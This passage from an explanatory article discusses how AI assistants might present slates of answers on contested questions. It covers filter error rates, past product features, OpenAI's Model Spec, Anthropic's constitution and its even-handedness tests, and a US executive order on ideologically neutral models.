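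*Safety checks.* Checks for dangerous instructions, private information and invented facts have to run on every answer a user might see. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and the filter catches 90% of those. A system that shows one answer then displays something unsafe in about 100 of every million requests, and a system that shows a slate of four does so in about 400. The slate also needs checks on the whole set for duplicates and for missing or lopsided viewpoints.

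Filters also block acceptable answers. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, about 8% of slates lose at least one answer. The wrongly blocked answers may also mostly express one viewpoint. Suppose that in the town, the filter blocks half of policy C's answers and none of the others'. If the software draws again from all three policies after each blocked answer, the share of residents who read "open" falls from 20% to about 11%. The software should instead draw another answer from the same policy, and the developer should record how often the filter blocks each policy.

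### What products have done

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 with an option to view other drafts of a reply. It dropped the option some time after renaming the chatbot Gemini in February 2024. The drafts were a slate only in form, because nobody had selected them to represent different viewpoints. A resident who asked about the cars might have received three drafts that all favoured limited hours.

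ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies to the same message and asks the user which is better. The purpose is to collect comparisons that OpenAI can use to improve its models, although the display resembles a slate. Standard preference training exaggerates majorities, so training on these comparisons can help produce a model that gives only one answer.

Image generators have made the most use of slates. Midjourney, for example, responds to a prompt with a grid of four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge or vary. A slate works well here because the choice is a matter of taste and people can compare four pictures at a glance. Four written arguments take longer to compare.

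### OpenAI's rules on contested questions

OpenAI has kept objectivity as the default through several versions of its Model Spec. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core idea of the February 2025 version as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* links that version to intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

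On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Most of the style rules are gone, but objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

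This rule affects per-user selection most. An assistant can give the case for open roads to a resident who asks for it. But if it notices complaints about parking and quietly switches to policy C, it is guessing at the resident's opinion, which the rule forbids. A slate fits the default well, but sampling one-sided recommendations does not, because each user would get a perspective they hadn't asked for.

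Other parts of the new Spec make the line harder to draw. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, describes several pages on using context such as a user's history. The model should adapt to this context without overgeneralising, and silently or naturally where possible. Silent adaptation is convenient when the assistant remembers that a user is vegetarian, but on a political question it could leave a user unaware that their history had shaped the answer.

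The commentary also quotes a passage on what a model should do when it suspects that a request isn't what the user would want on reflection. A model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model can instead mention a consequence the user has overlooked, as it might before someone sends an angry email, and leave the decision to them. An assistant could therefore give a resident the requested case for open roads and add that other residents have strong reasons for a ban. Mowshowitz summarizes the approach to ambiguous requests as covering every plausible meaning if the model can, which is another argument for a slate.

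Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for sorting questions, where almost all the difficulty is in borderline cases such as a medical choice that also involves religious values. The rules also describe goals rather than current behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*) and has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

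### Anthropic's constitution and the White House requirement

Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The two approaches give similar results on contested politics. Under the version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. Anthropic thus separates contested questions from factual ones much as the sorting procedure does.

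Anthropic also tests its models for even-handedness. In a method it published in November 2025, researchers send a model pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. They compare the quality of the two replies, and check for refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views. In the town, the pair might be requests for an essay in favour of the ban and an essay in favour of open roads. The comparison would show whether a developer had trained policy A to argue well and policy C to argue badly. It wouldn't show whether a resident who asks a neutral question learns about limited hours, so a developer who wants good slates also needs a coverage test.

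In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 also directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to put the requirement into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

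The order covers what agencies buy, not what companies offer the public. For a contractor, a slate that labels its viewpoints seems compatible with the order, as does a policy that the user has openly chosen. Mixture sampling from one-sided policies would be harder to defend. The answers might be balanced across thousands of users, but each user would see a single partisan recommendation, with no sign of the judgment behind it unless the system disclosed that it had sampled the answer from a mix of policies.
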